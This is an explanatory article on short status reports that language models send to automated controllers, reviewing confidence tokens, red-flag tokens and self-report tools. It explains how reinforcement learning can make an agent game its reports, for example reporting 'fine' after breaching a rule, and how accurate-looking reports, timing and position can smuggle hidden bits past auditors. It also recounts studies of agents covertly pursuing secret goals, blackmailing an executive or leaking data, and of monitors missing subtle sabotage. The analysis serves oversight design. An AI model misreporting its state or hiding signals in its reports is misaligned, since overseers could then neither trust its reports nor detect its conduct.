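# Hidden Signals and Gaming in the Short Status Reports Models Send to Automated Systems

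## What a compact self-report is and how it can mislead

A compact self-report, or status report, is a very short output in which a language model describes its own state or conduct. It may be a marker that stands for "uncertain", a flag for harmful content or a call to a reporting tool. The model chooses the report from a small, fixed set of values, and designers publish a meaning for each one. Usually, software called the controller reads the value and acts on it without examining the rest of the model's work. A controller that relies on the published meaning will make mistakes if the model has learned in training to report what was rewarded instead of what is true. The reports may also carry additional information to a reader the designers did not intend.

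### From tokens to status reports

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step then draws the next token, as Yan, Chu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026).

A designer who wants a status report can add a special token to that list, one with no use in ordinary text. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a token meaning "I don't know" to several existing models. They gave it a random starting representation and continued training the models on ordinary text. Whenever a model's top prediction for the next word was wrong, the training target moved some of the target probability, at most half, from the right word to the new token. A fixed string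 of ordinary tokens can serve the same purpose, and "status token" here refers to both.

Developers usually teach a model such habits after its main training, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set of examples of the output they want, here transcripts with the right status value in the right place. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard recipe in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) begins with fine-tuning on instructions and then moves to reinforcement learning. Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), so developers often train a second model on a limited number of ratings and use it to supply the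 rewards, which then only approximate what people want. A model can learn mistakes from its fine-tuning examples, and reinforcement learning can teach it to send false status reports if those score well.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, name four things a controller can do after it receives a report: fetch evidence, ask the user a clarifying question, call a tool, or decline to answer. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to emit an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning, while a lookup can still change the answer.

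For example, an agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) might end each step of a 50-step task with one of four status values.

| Status value | Published meaning | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| fine | The chance that this step is wrong is below one in five | Continues |
| unsure | The chance that this step is wrong is one in five or more | Fetches help in the form of evidence |
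| need help | The agent cannot settle this step alone | Fetches help from a person or a stronger model |
| rule broken | The step breached a rule of the task | Stops the task |

The controller receives only a column of up to 50 such values. This makes it fast and keeps its compute use low, but everything it does depends on how the agent chooses among four words.

### Honest error, gaming and covert signalling

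At step 12 the agent copies a figure from an outdated table and reports "fine". Nothing inside the model marks the figure as doubtful, so the report is wrong for the same reason the work is. This is an honest error, meaning that the model does not know its own state. Here, a model "knows" something only in the sense that the information is present inside it, where other questions or measurements of its internal activity could reveal it.

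Such knowledge does seem to exist in some cases. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on a method for training a separate honest persona, cites introspection research with causal evidence linking models' self-reports to their internal states. But Guo and colleagues point out that a model may encode internally that its reasoning is fragile and still give a fluent, confident answer. This can happen even if training never rewarded the omission, because the model may simply not have learned to report what it encodes.

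Gaming differs because the model has the information it needs to report accurately, but the reward favours a false report. At step 31 the agent opens a file that the rules forbid it to open. If it reports "rule broken", the controller stops the task and the run earns 0 points. If it reports "fine" and finishes, the run earns 10 points, or −20 if a spot check catches the breach. If the checks catch one such breach in twenty, the false report earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 points, compared with 0 for the true one. With these rewards, reinforcement learning will favour "fine" whether or not the model has anything resembling a plan to deceive.

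Training can also encourage too many warnings. If "need help" brings in a stronger model that does the hard part, and the agent incurs no penalty, then training will favour "need help" on steps the agent could have managed. One response is to score honesty separately from the task. *Split Personality Training* describes earlier work that did this by having models write a separate confession after the main answer. In principle, a designer can tell gaming from honest error by changing the rewards for the reports, because gamed reports should shift with the rewards while honest errors should stay roughly the same.

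An agent can send covert signals using only true reports. Suppose the agent handles customer accounts, and another program can read the status log but must not receive any information about the customers. At step 40 the agent gets stuck on a doubtful figure, so "unsure" and "need help" are both true. It reports "need help" if a particular customer is in debt and "unsure" if not. Anyone who checks the report against the step will find it correct, but a reader who knows the code can tell whether the customer is in debt. The log has become a covert channel, a path that carries information its designers did not intend it to carry.

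A model can hide a signal outside the value it reports. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, lists the leaks that remain after strict controls on what agents may send: the interval between calls, the length of an output, whether the agent makes a call at all, and the selection among several legitimate wordings. A one-token report has a constant length, which removes that leak. The other leaks remain in some form. A request for help may be equally justified at step 20 or step 21, and a reader can measure whether a "fine" came after one second or three. Looser formats leave more room for signals. In the structured status message that *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) uses as an example, the order of the fields and the choice between synonyms could each encode bits.

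### Bits, and how an accurate report can carry a signal

This kind of leak is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. The tutorial *Information Theory* (2018) uses the example of a fork in the road, where an instruction to go left or right supplies one bit. Two forks in a row lead to four destinations, so a choice among four equally likely values carries two bits. The agent's four status values therefore carry at most two bits per step, and less in practice, because a log in which nine of ten entries are "fine" is easy to predict.

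How much a report reveals about some particular thing is a separate quantity, mutual information. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, describe it as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Let X be a fair coin, so that H(X) is one bit. If a report Y always matches the coin, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If the report matches nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the report conveys about 0.53. If it matches half the time, as a guess would, the mutual information is zero and the two are independent.

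A status report can have high mutual information with the agent's true state, as a good one should, and also with something else. Suppose that on 10 of the 50 steps, the chance of error is so close to the one-in-five line between "fine" and "unsure" that the agent cannot tell which side it is on. An ordinary agent's reports on these steps are split about evenly between the two words, as if it were tossing a coin. Another agent could use the same steps to send a secret, reporting "fine" for a 0 and "unsure" for a 1. If the secret's digits are as evenly mixed as coin tosses and unrelated to which steps turn out to be wrong, every accuracy figure keeps its expected value, including the error rates among steps marked "fine" and among steps marked "unsure". An auditor who compares reports with outcomes therefore cannot tell the two agents apart, however many runs they check.

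Yet the ten reports have together delivered ten bits, enough to identify one customer in a list of 1,024.

Accuracy tests miss this signal because they compare the report with the truth, and the signal is in the choice among values that the truth permits. It can be measured as the mutual information between the report and the secret, with the true state held fixed. This is one bit on each borderline step and zero on a step where the truth permits only one value. A given model may not be able to carry out such a scheme.

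### The confinement problem and the prisoners' problem

Computer scientists met the same difficulty long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot leak its customer's data. One possible leak was the bill for the service, which the program's owner must see. Even a bill in a restricted form could hide a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson also observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a badly done job, which leaves wrong outputs as evidence.

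The status report is much like that bill. The sharpest form of the question comes from arms control, where the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons asked whether a message can be open to inspection, correct, and still hold a secret. In 1978, as Simmons recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures, extra data that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge. Simmons found that the signatures could host a hidden channel, and ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo.

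In 1983 Simmons recast the discovery as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages, but only if the warden's agents carry them and the content is completely open and looks harmless. The warden also hopes to trick one prisoner with a forged message. The prisoners accept these terms because they have no other way to communicate, but they insist on being able to authenticate what they receive. They must then pass their plan through messages that the warden can read and understand.

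*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the simplest solution. The prisoners have two secret encryption keys and the warden has one decryption key that works for both, so each message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The sender encrypts with one key to send a hidden 0 and with the other to send a hidden 1. The warden decrypts what was sent, finds the agreed message and concludes that it conceals nothing, which Simmons grants is technically true. The receiver also decrypts it, then encrypts the text again with each secret key to see which result matches the form that arrived.

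In the status log, the agent is the sender, the controller or an auditor is the warden, and any program or person with access to the log may be the receiver. On a borderline step, "fine" and "unsure" correspond to the two encrypted forms.

In Simmons's original scheme, each hidden bit used up one bit of authentication, so hiding a message weakened the prisoners' protection against forgery. In the later signature schemes, a signed message had three equal parts, one for the message, one for authentication and one that was unused. Simmons put the hidden message in the unused part without affecting the other two. Borderline steps are like that unused part. An honest agent would have settled them by chance, so the signal in the example does not reduce accuracy.

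### How much direct evidence there is

The prisoners' technique is now called steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary so that no one notices the message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, report early signs of this ability in current language models. They also warn against judging text by its appearance, since text with hidden content can look normal and odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. A status report gives a reader even less to examine, because every "unsure" looks the same whether or not it carries a hidden message.

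Few experiments directly test covert signalling through trained status tokens. The 148 methods that Yan and colleagues survey hide messages in natural-language text, where a sender has thousands of words to vary. Much of the case about status reports therefore rests on capacity theory, which gives an upper limit on what a set of values could convey, and on experiments with related messages. In the closest experiment, *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models with no code agreed in advance learned to pass a private value with four options by choosing among four faithful summaries. Their accuracy was 95%, where guessing would give 25%. Models also appear to hide short messages more easily than chains of reasoning, as the title of *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) indicates.

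A capacity bound holds however capable the model is, but it gives only a maximum, and actual leakage may be far lower or zero. The experiments show what certain models did with whole sentences, in games that rewarded the sender and receiver when the receiver recovered the secret. A designer can neither assume nor rule out that the same models would pass secrets through four trained status values in a task that doesn't reward it.

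## Choosing a status signal: the designs tried and how well they work

Designing a status report involves four choices: how many values the model can pick from, whether it reports during or after the work, whether the report has a fixed place in the output, and what the controller does with it. The agent in the 50-step example picks from four values and reports during the task, at a fixed place in its output.

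The design choices affect one another. If a report can appear anywhere, the model can raise an alarm as soon as something goes wrong. But the controller then has to treat silence as "fine", and it cannot tell whether the model judged a step sound or never judged it. Requiring a report at a fixed place forces the model to make a judgement every time. A report that comes after the work can draw on all of it, which helps the controller decide whether to trust an answer, but it comes too late to prevent an action. Since 2024 researchers have trained and tested several combinations, mostly on small open models.

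### Confidence tokens and the "I don't know" token

In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2025, first released in October 2024), Chuang, Sarma and colleagues added two tokens, "confident" and "unconfident", to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to end every answer with one of them.

Chuang and colleagues ran the model on questions with known answers, attached the confident token to each answer it got right and the unconfident token to each answer it got wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This could also teach the model its own wrong answers, so for those examples they trained it only on the token, not on the words of the answer. Without this precaution, the whole system answered less accurately.

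The controller does not have to take the token at face value. It can read the probability that the model gives to each of the two tokens and compute a score:

c = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident)).

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. When the score falls below a chosen threshold, the controller sends the question to a larger, more expensive model. The smaller model was Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). To match the 70-billion-parameter version working alone, the controller had to send the larger model 39% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and 65% of maths word problems.

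The signal depends on the training material. When Chuang and colleagues trained the tokens on a different set of questions and then tested Llama on MMLU, the share rose from 39% to about 70%. They call the loss from such transfers slight, which is fair for the other small model they tested, Mistral 7B (70% to 75%), but not for Llama.

Their results also show that a useful signal needs more than good calibration, which is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help a controller choose which questions to forward. On medical exam questions, Chuang and colleagues compared their tokens with confidence scores taken from the probabilities of the answers. The answer probabilities had a slightly smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.059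 against 0.066), but the controller had to forward 80% of the questions when it used them, compared with only 40% when it used the tokens.

The "I don't know" token that Cohen and colleagues introduced in December 2024 has one value and no fixed place, since it competes with ordinary words at every position. The share of the training target that moves from the right word to the token, λ, depends on how badly the model missed:

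λ = ½ × (1 − P(right word) / P(top word)).

If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.1 and its favourite wrong word 0.4, then λ is 0.375.

A simpler version of this training failed because the model learned to put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere. Cohen and colleagues prevented this with the cap of one half and a penalty for giving the token any probability when the model's prediction was right. Even then, training broke down in the two smallest models they tried, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters.

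The token made Mistral 7B's attempted answers more accurate, but how many correct answers the model lost varied from test to test. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the original model answered 52.0% of questions correctly. After training, 72.5% of the answers it attempted were right, and it still answered 52.0% of all questions correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts, accuracy among attempted answers rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%, a loss of about two in five correct answers.

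An older method, which needs no training, did nearly as well as the token on most datasets. It samples several answers and treats the question as unknown if they disagree. On TriviaQA, 68.5% of its attempted answers were correct. The token's main advantage there is that it needs only one pass through the model.

The token's published meaning is also broader than its name suggests. The model learned to emit it where it failed to predict the next word in ordinary text, and a word can be hard to predict even when the model isn't missing any knowledge. When Cohen and colleagues tested summarisation, they had to ignore the token because the model was likely to emit it somewhere in any long text. They suggest limiting the training to words that carry facts, such as names.

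### Flagging harmful text as it appears

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) also let the model emit its signal anywhere in its output, but the signal reports harm instead of doubt. Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker who gets past the refusal receives the full answer. The model can still emit a red flag token after the refusal has failed, at any point where the text is harmful or about to become so.

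They trained the model to minimise the sum of three terms, each with its own weight:

- a flag term, which is low when the model gives the red flag a high probability at the positions leading up to a randomly chosen point in a harmful answer
- an after-flag term, which grows if the text following the flag departs from what the original model would have written
- a harmless-text term, which grows if the answers to harmless requests change.

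The last two terms keep the flag from changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Neither they nor the flag term makes the harmful answer itself more likely, so developers can add the flag to a model that has already had ordinary safety training.

The controller reads the flag's probability at every position and blocks the text if that probability crosses a threshold, which was 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for Mistral 7B. The model therefore seldom has to emit the flag for the controller to act, and the signal's meaning depends on the threshold as much as on the token. The design works only if the provider can see these probabilities and withhold text before the user receives it.

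Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the models with 159 harmful requests. In some attacks they wrote the opening words of a compliant answer, and in others they asked up to 16 times until the model complied. The defence stopped nearly all of these attacks on all three models, but they also counted refusals as successes, so the result is not due to the flag alone. When they disabled the models' ability to refuse by editing internal activity, the flag still worked in Llama but failed in the other two, though someone with that much access could ignore the flag anyway.

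The developers also tested the choice of position by training a version in which the flag always comes at the start of the answer. It did about as well as the free-position version against ordinary attacks. The two differed after an attacker had fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples and the developers had restored the flag by reapplying its training, stored as a separate set of weight changes. The restored flag separated harmful from harmless requests much better with a free position than with a fixed one. The evidence for the free position is strongest in this one setting, on one model with 3 billion parameters. The flag also worked in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens in which the harmful request came after several harmless exchanges, even though each training example had only one exchange.

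### Marking doubt during the reasoning

Guo and colleagues used 11,000 factual questions to train Llama 3.1 8B to use the "uncertain" marker, first by fine-tuning it on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was highest for a correct answer without the marker and lowest for a wrong answer without it. The low reward is meant to discourage silent failures, which are errors the model does not report.

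Silent failures, meaning wrong answers that sounded confident and carried no marker, fell from 48.5% of wrong answers before training to 4.3% after. Most wrong answers still sounded confident after training, but they now carried the marker. The share of wrong answers with both features rose from 35.0% to 80.1%.

In one test, Guo and colleagues combined the marker with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They report 88.2% coverage for the combination, which sent 576 of 653 wrong answers to retrieval, an automatic lookup of outside evidence. The marker alone appeared in about 499 of the 653 wrong answers, or 76%.

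In another test, across six sets of questions, wrong answers with the marker made up 58.7% of all responses. The paper describes this figure as the share of wrong answers that carried the marker, but its breakdown shows that it is a share of all responses. Right answers with the marker made up another 10.2%, and the two figures add up to the 68.9% of responses in which the marker appeared. Since 71.5% of all responses were wrong, the marker appeared in 58.7 / 71.5, or about 82%, of wrong answers. The two tests therefore agree fairly well about the marker alone, which appears in roughly three quarters to four fifths of wrong answers.

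The marker also appeared in 36% to 41% of correct answers, depending on the training run, on 1,100 questions held back from training. In one example, the model correctly named 1966 as the year England last won the World Cup, then emitted the marker over a quibble about the question's wording. Wrong answers without the marker tend to look different. Asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the model immediately answered "golf" (the right answer is water polo), without writing any reasoning in which a doubt could have surfaced.

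The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an answer is right. When Guo and colleagues compared their trained system with other error detectors, 71.9% of the answers that triggered no alarm were correct. A probe on the original model, without marker training, caught 85.6% of that model's errors, close to the trained system's 88.3%. Answers that passed the probe were correct 65.3% of the time. Some of the trained system's advantage in the accuracy of unflagged answers arises because training also made the model answer more questions correctly.

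Guo and colleagues also trained a version that states a confidence score after the answer, which allows a comparison of timing. On 2,500 questions, the model answered 25.9% correctly without lookups and 28.4% when it looked up evidence every time. When the marker triggered lookups, it answered 40.9% correctly and looked up evidence for 61.4% of questions. When the final score triggered them, it answered 41.6% correctly and looked up evidence for 48.1%.

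The later report looks better on these numbers, but the test could not measure the benefit of an early one, because the model always completed an answer, fetched evidence if the trigger fired, and answered again. For an agent that might delete a file at step 12, a warning at that step is far more useful than a low score at step 50. Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions, and note that agents with longer tasks may need several markers for different kinds of failure.

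### Reporting misconduct through a tool call

In the running example, an agent that sends "rule broken" has to report its own misconduct, which is harder than admitting doubt. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a tool named report_scheming() whenever the agents covertly pursued a forbidden goal. The report has one possible value, and an agent can send it at any step, alongside the act it describes.

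Lee and colleagues set up 45 simulated environments and instructed the agent to complete a user's task while secretly pursuing a second one. A labeller with access to the full instructions identified every tool call that served the secret task, and the researchers inserted a report_scheming() call beside each one. After filtering, they had about 400 contrasting pairs of runs per model, which they used to fine-tune GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wanted to make the reporting call such a habitual part of covert action that an agent would find it hard to act covertly without making the call. They did not try to make the agents more honest or change their goals.

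For the tests they used 15 other environments, which covered programming, system administration and office work. Half of the runs had more than about 40 to 50 tool calls, roughly twice the length of the training runs and similar to the 50-step task. They measured the rate of undetected successful attacks:

P(attack succeeds) × P(attack goes undetected, given that it succeeds).

This rate fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rate can fall because an agent attacks less or because it gives itself away more often. GPT-4.1 still carried out attacks about as successfully as before, so its improvement came from detection. On harmless runs, the agents almost never called the tool.

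Training the model to ignore harmful instructions, an alternative to the reporting tool, also reduced undetected attacks, but in one version compliance with the operator's legitimate instructions fell from 97% to 4%. The reporting tool avoids this because it leaves the agent's other behaviour alone. It also needs no extra questioning after the run, unlike OpenAI's method, which asks the model for a separate confession.

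The most useful result for a designer is the comparison with an outside monitor, a separate model that reads the agent's actions for signs of misconduct. When Lee and colleagues set the monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, it missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the self-reports caught. The missed attacks tended to be ones in which each action looks ordinary, such as a hidden flaw in a long program or a series of bookings that favours expensive flights. The monitor did as well as the self-reports or better when a single action, such as downloading malware, revealed the attack. No single defence withstood attacks in which Lee and colleagues optimised the agent's instructions against it, and the combination of self-reports and monitoring resisted them best.

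In most of these tests, the agents misbehaved because they were instructed to. Lee and colleagues therefore added a test without such instructions, in which an agent managing a simulated company inbox discovers that an executive wants to replace it and can blackmail the executive or leak confidential information. The habit of reporting carried over to this setting and became stronger with more training pairs. This is encouraging, although an agent that had learned during training to conceal its conduct would be a harder case than a model placed in a tempting situation.

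### Asking for reports without training

Asking for a confidence rating in the prompt takes less effort than training a model to report one. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tried this with four open models of 7 to 14.7 billion parameters. After each step of a maths problem, the model had to output its confidence in that step and in all the work so far, both as percentages. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, then located the first wrong step in each of 2,017 flawed solutions without seeing the percentages.

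At the step where the work first went wrong, average confidence in the work so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence dropped by at least ten points at 8.7% of these errors in Llama 3.1 8B and at no more than 1.6% in the other models.

Theron measures the signal's quality by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step has lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound step, counting a tie as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561.

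Without that restriction, they scored between 0.502 and 0.600. The step number alone would have been more useful to a controller than the model's stated confidence. It scored 0.692 to 0.739, because Theron labelled every step from the first error onwards as wrong, so later steps were more likely to be labelled wrong.

Untrained models are also unreliable when they describe their general conduct. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares what 14 models say about their habits with what they do in everyday agent tasks. When asked how they handle their own mistakes, the models chose explicit admission in 96.4% of responses, even though the instructions asked for typical rather than ideal behaviour. In the tasks, they explicitly admitted the mistake in 22.9% of the observed cases. A question about habits is different from a report on a particular step, but the gap is a reason not to accept a model's assurance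 that it would report "rule broken" after breaking a rule.

Theron tested no frontier model and no model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so we can't assume the near-chance scores apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The result agrees with what Guo and colleagues saw in their own small model before training. When they only described the "uncertain" marker in the prompt, the model triggered a lookup on 3.5% of questions, although it answered most of the questions incorrectly.

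### What false alarms cost

A controller that acts on a false alarm can damage good work. Theron measured this by replacing the models' confidence ratings with artificial ones and letting the models continue. At a wrong step, a rating of 10% instead of 95% raised the share of problems solved by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The models could respond to low ratings even though they had failed to express doubt themselves.

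The same low ratings on sound work also led the models to abandon correct solutions. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B with an added instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was low. It solved 53.4% of problems, down from 76.2%.

Whether a controller should act on an alarm depends on what share of the agent's alarms are real, and that share can be surprisingly low. Suppose that 1% of the agent's steps are bad, and that the agent flags 80% of the bad steps and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. In 200 runs of 50 steps each, 100 steps are bad and 9,900 are good. The agent raises 80 real alarms and 198 false ones, so only about 29% of its alarms are real.

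Catching more bad steps would help little, since even if the agent caught all of them, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only to 34%. If it still caught 80% of bad steps but cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, that share would rise to about 80%. When bad steps are rare, a designer should look at the false-alarm rate first.

Theron derives the point at which acting on alarms starts to pay. If an intervention gains g points on wrong steps and loses l points on sound ones, the share of real alarms has to exceed

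l / (g + l).

For Llama with the re-examination instruction, the gain was 15.9 points and the loss 22.8, so at least 58.9% of alarms would have to be real for the gains from intervening to offset the losses. Across the four models, with and without that instruction, the required share ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%. If 29% of alarms were real, intervening would help on balance in only two of the eight combinations, and in one of those by barely a point.

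False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each step has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a faultless 50-step run has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finishing without one. If every alarm stopped the task, the controller would stop nearly two thirds of faultless runs.

Published results also look better than what a deployed agent is likely to achieve, because the tests contain a higher share of the cases the signal is meant to catch. When Guo and colleagues' system triggered a lookup, the answer was wrong 83.2% of the time, but random alarms would have been right about 59% of the time because 59% of all answers in that test were wrong. In one of their training runs, the marker caught 73% of wrong answers and flagged 41% of right ones. At those rates, in a task with 1% bad steps, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. The marker would probably fire less often on easier work, so the true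 figure may be higher, but a designer has to measure it on the actual task. The same caution applies to the red flag results, since Xhonneux and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

### What speaks for each design

| Design | Values | Timing | Position | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tokens | Two | After the answer | Fixed | Passes the question on or declines to answer |
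| "I don't know" token | One | During the answer | Free | Treats the question as unanswered |
| Red flag token | One, read as a probability | During the answer | Free | Blocks the text |
| "Uncertain" marker | One | During the reasoning | Free | Fetches evidence |
| report_scheming() | One | During the task | Free | Registers misconduct |
| Prompted percentages | 0 to 100 | After each step | Fixed | Backtracks or abandons a line of work |

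Confidence tokens suit a controller that makes one decision about a finished answer. They take little compute to train, and an operator can trade cost against accuracy by changing the threshold, without retraining. The "I don't know" token needs no labelled questions, so a developer can add it before knowing what the model will be used for. But it requires further training on about a billion tokens of text, and the model stops giving some correct answers.

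The red flag token suits a provider that already controls what users see, because it leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged and Xhonneux and colleagues could train it on a single graphics processor. The "uncertain" marker is most useful where errors are common and a lookup takes few resources, since a controller can then act on many false alarms without much waste. The reporting tool has the strongest results on long agent tasks, and it catches misconduct that is hard for an outside monitor to recognise. It should run alongside such a monitor. Prompted percentages have little advantage beyond needing few resources, at least in small models.

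None of these experiments tested a report like the agent's, which combines doubt, requests for help and misconduct in one set of four values. The evidence favours handling them separately. "Unsure" leads only to a lookup, so frequent false alarms are acceptable, provided that the agent does not then discard sound work. "Rule broken" stops the task, so it needs a very low false-alarm rate or a second check before the controller acts. A designer could keep a fixed report of doubt at the end of each step and have the agent report breaches as they happen, through a tool it can call at any moment. However, the agent could also hide information in the timing of those calls.

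## Counting the hidden information a status report could carry

Any choice the agent makes about its reports can carry information, including which value it picks, when it reports and whether it reports at all. Millen (1987) pointed out that even the error messages a computer gives when it denies access to its files can act as covert channels.

The most an agent could hide depends on how many different logs it can produce. If each possible log stands for a different message, the number of logs is also the largest number of messages, whatever code the agent and its reader use. Singling out one of N equally likely messages takes log₂ N bits. With four values at each of 50 steps there are 4⁵⁰ possible logs, so the ceiling is

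50 × log₂ 4 = 100 bits.

An agent that used all 100 bits for a hidden message would pick every status value to suit that message and report nothing about its work. An agent's hidden capacity is the largest number of bits per report that it could convey beyond the published meaning. In practice, this is less than 100 because overseers will notice reports that are wrong too often or look too unusual.

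### Position, probabilities and timing

The controller stops the task when it receives "rule broken", which reduces the number of possible logs. Each log either runs to full length using only the other three values or ends at its first "rule broken". This leaves about 1.5 × 3⁵⁰ logs, or 79.8 bits. The calculations below ignore the early stop because the 100-bit figure is simpler and still a valid maximum.

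When a report has no fixed place, its position can also carry information. A model that may emit one optional marker anywhere in 500 tokens has 501 possibilities, including leaving it out. That is about 9 bits, even though the marker itself has only one value. Allowing up to three markers raises the total to about 24 bits. If an agent may call a tool for reporting breaches at most once, at any of 50 steps, the choice of when or whether to call it can carry log₂ 51, or 5.7 bits.

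Exposing token probabilities can greatly increase the amount of hidden information a report could carry. A log that records only "confident" or "unconfident" carries at most one bit per report. If it records the confidence score to two decimal places, there are 101 possible scores, so each report can carry up to 6.7 bits. A model would need very fine control over its own probabilities to use all 6.7 bits, so the actual amount is probably much lower.

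The timing of a report can also carry hidden information. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish a storage channel, where the reader sees different responses, from a timing channel, where the reader sees the same response after different delays. A status log can be both. If a reader can reliably tell a report that took one second from one that took three, each report carries up to one extra bit.

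Moskowitz and Kang measure the speed of a timing channel as the information per report divided by the average time per report, and they let the sender choose how often to use each delay. If an agent waits either one or three seconds before each report and uses both delays equally often, it sends 0.5 bits per second. The rate rises to 0.55 bits per second if it uses the short delay about 68% of the time.

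| What the agent can vary | Possible choices | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four values at each of 50 steps | 4⁵⁰ | 100 |
| The same, if "rule broken" ends the log | about 1.5 × 3⁵⁰ | 79.8 |
| One optional marker in 500 tokens | 501 | 9.0 |
| Up to three markers in 500 tokens | about 20.8 million | 24.3 |
| A two-decimal score at each of 50 steps | 101⁵⁰ | 333 |
| One of two delays at each of 50 steps | 2⁵⁰ | 50 |

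*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook for the US government's computer security evaluations, advises evaluators to calculate a channel's maximum speed as if only the sender and receiver were running. Other programs on a busy server would blur the delays. They can cut a channel's speed by up to about 75%, but not on every machine or at every moment. Gligor adds the speeds of channels that work in parallel, so four status values and two delays give the agent up to 150 bits per task.

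### What an accuracy requirement leaves

Most of those 150 bits are useless to an agent that has to keep its reports accurate. The bound below comes from a short derivation made here, not from a published paper. It rests on four assumptions:

- Exactly one of the K status values is true at each step.
- The reader knows which value is true.
- Overseers tolerate a share e of wrong reports, wherever they fall and whichever wrong values they contain.
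- The secret is unrelated to the true states, and only the values of the reports carry it.

At each step the reader can see whether the report is wrong. This is a yes-or-no event with probability e, and it carries at most

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits. When a report is wrong, the agent can also choose among K − 1 false values, which adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits. It can do this only in a share e of the reports. Together,

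hidden capacity per report ≤ H(e) + e log₂(K − 1).

For e = 2% and K = 4, the first term is 0.141 bits and the second is 0.032. The sum is about 0.173 bits per report, or 8.7 bits per 50-step task.

At a 2% error rate, an agent sends an average of one wrong report in a task with 50 reports. It can place that report at any of 50 steps and give it any of three false values, or send no wrong report at all. Those 151 possibilities amount to 7.2 bits. The rest of the total comes from being able to send two or three wrong reports in some tasks and none in others while keeping the average at 2%.

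Research on hiding messages in images uses a similar measure. *Steganographic Codes* defines hiding capacity as the highest message rate possible when the sender may change only a limited share of the elements. In its simple example method, every pixel carries one message bit and about half the pixels have to change, so each change carries two bits. At the 2% limit, the agent gets more than eight bits from each wrong report, because wrong reports are so rare that the position of each one carries a lot of information.

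| Tolerated share of wrong reports | Bits per report, at most | Bits per 50-step task, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.65 |
| 0.5% | 0.053 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.173 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 0.627 | 31.4 |
| 75% | 2 | 100 |

Tightening the limit on wrong reports from 2% to 0.1% makes them 20 times rarer but cuts the capacity only by a factor of about 13. A 75% limit has no effect, because an agent picking at random among four values would be wrong 75% of the time.

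Trained signals fail to match the outcome far more than 2% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' test across six sets of questions, false alarms and missed errors together made up 23% of responses. If an auditor can compare the marker only with the outcome and has to accept that rate, a two-valued report could carry at most 0.78 bits of hidden information, out of a possible one. Many of those mismatches may be honest doubts about answers that happened to be right, but the auditor can't tell which.

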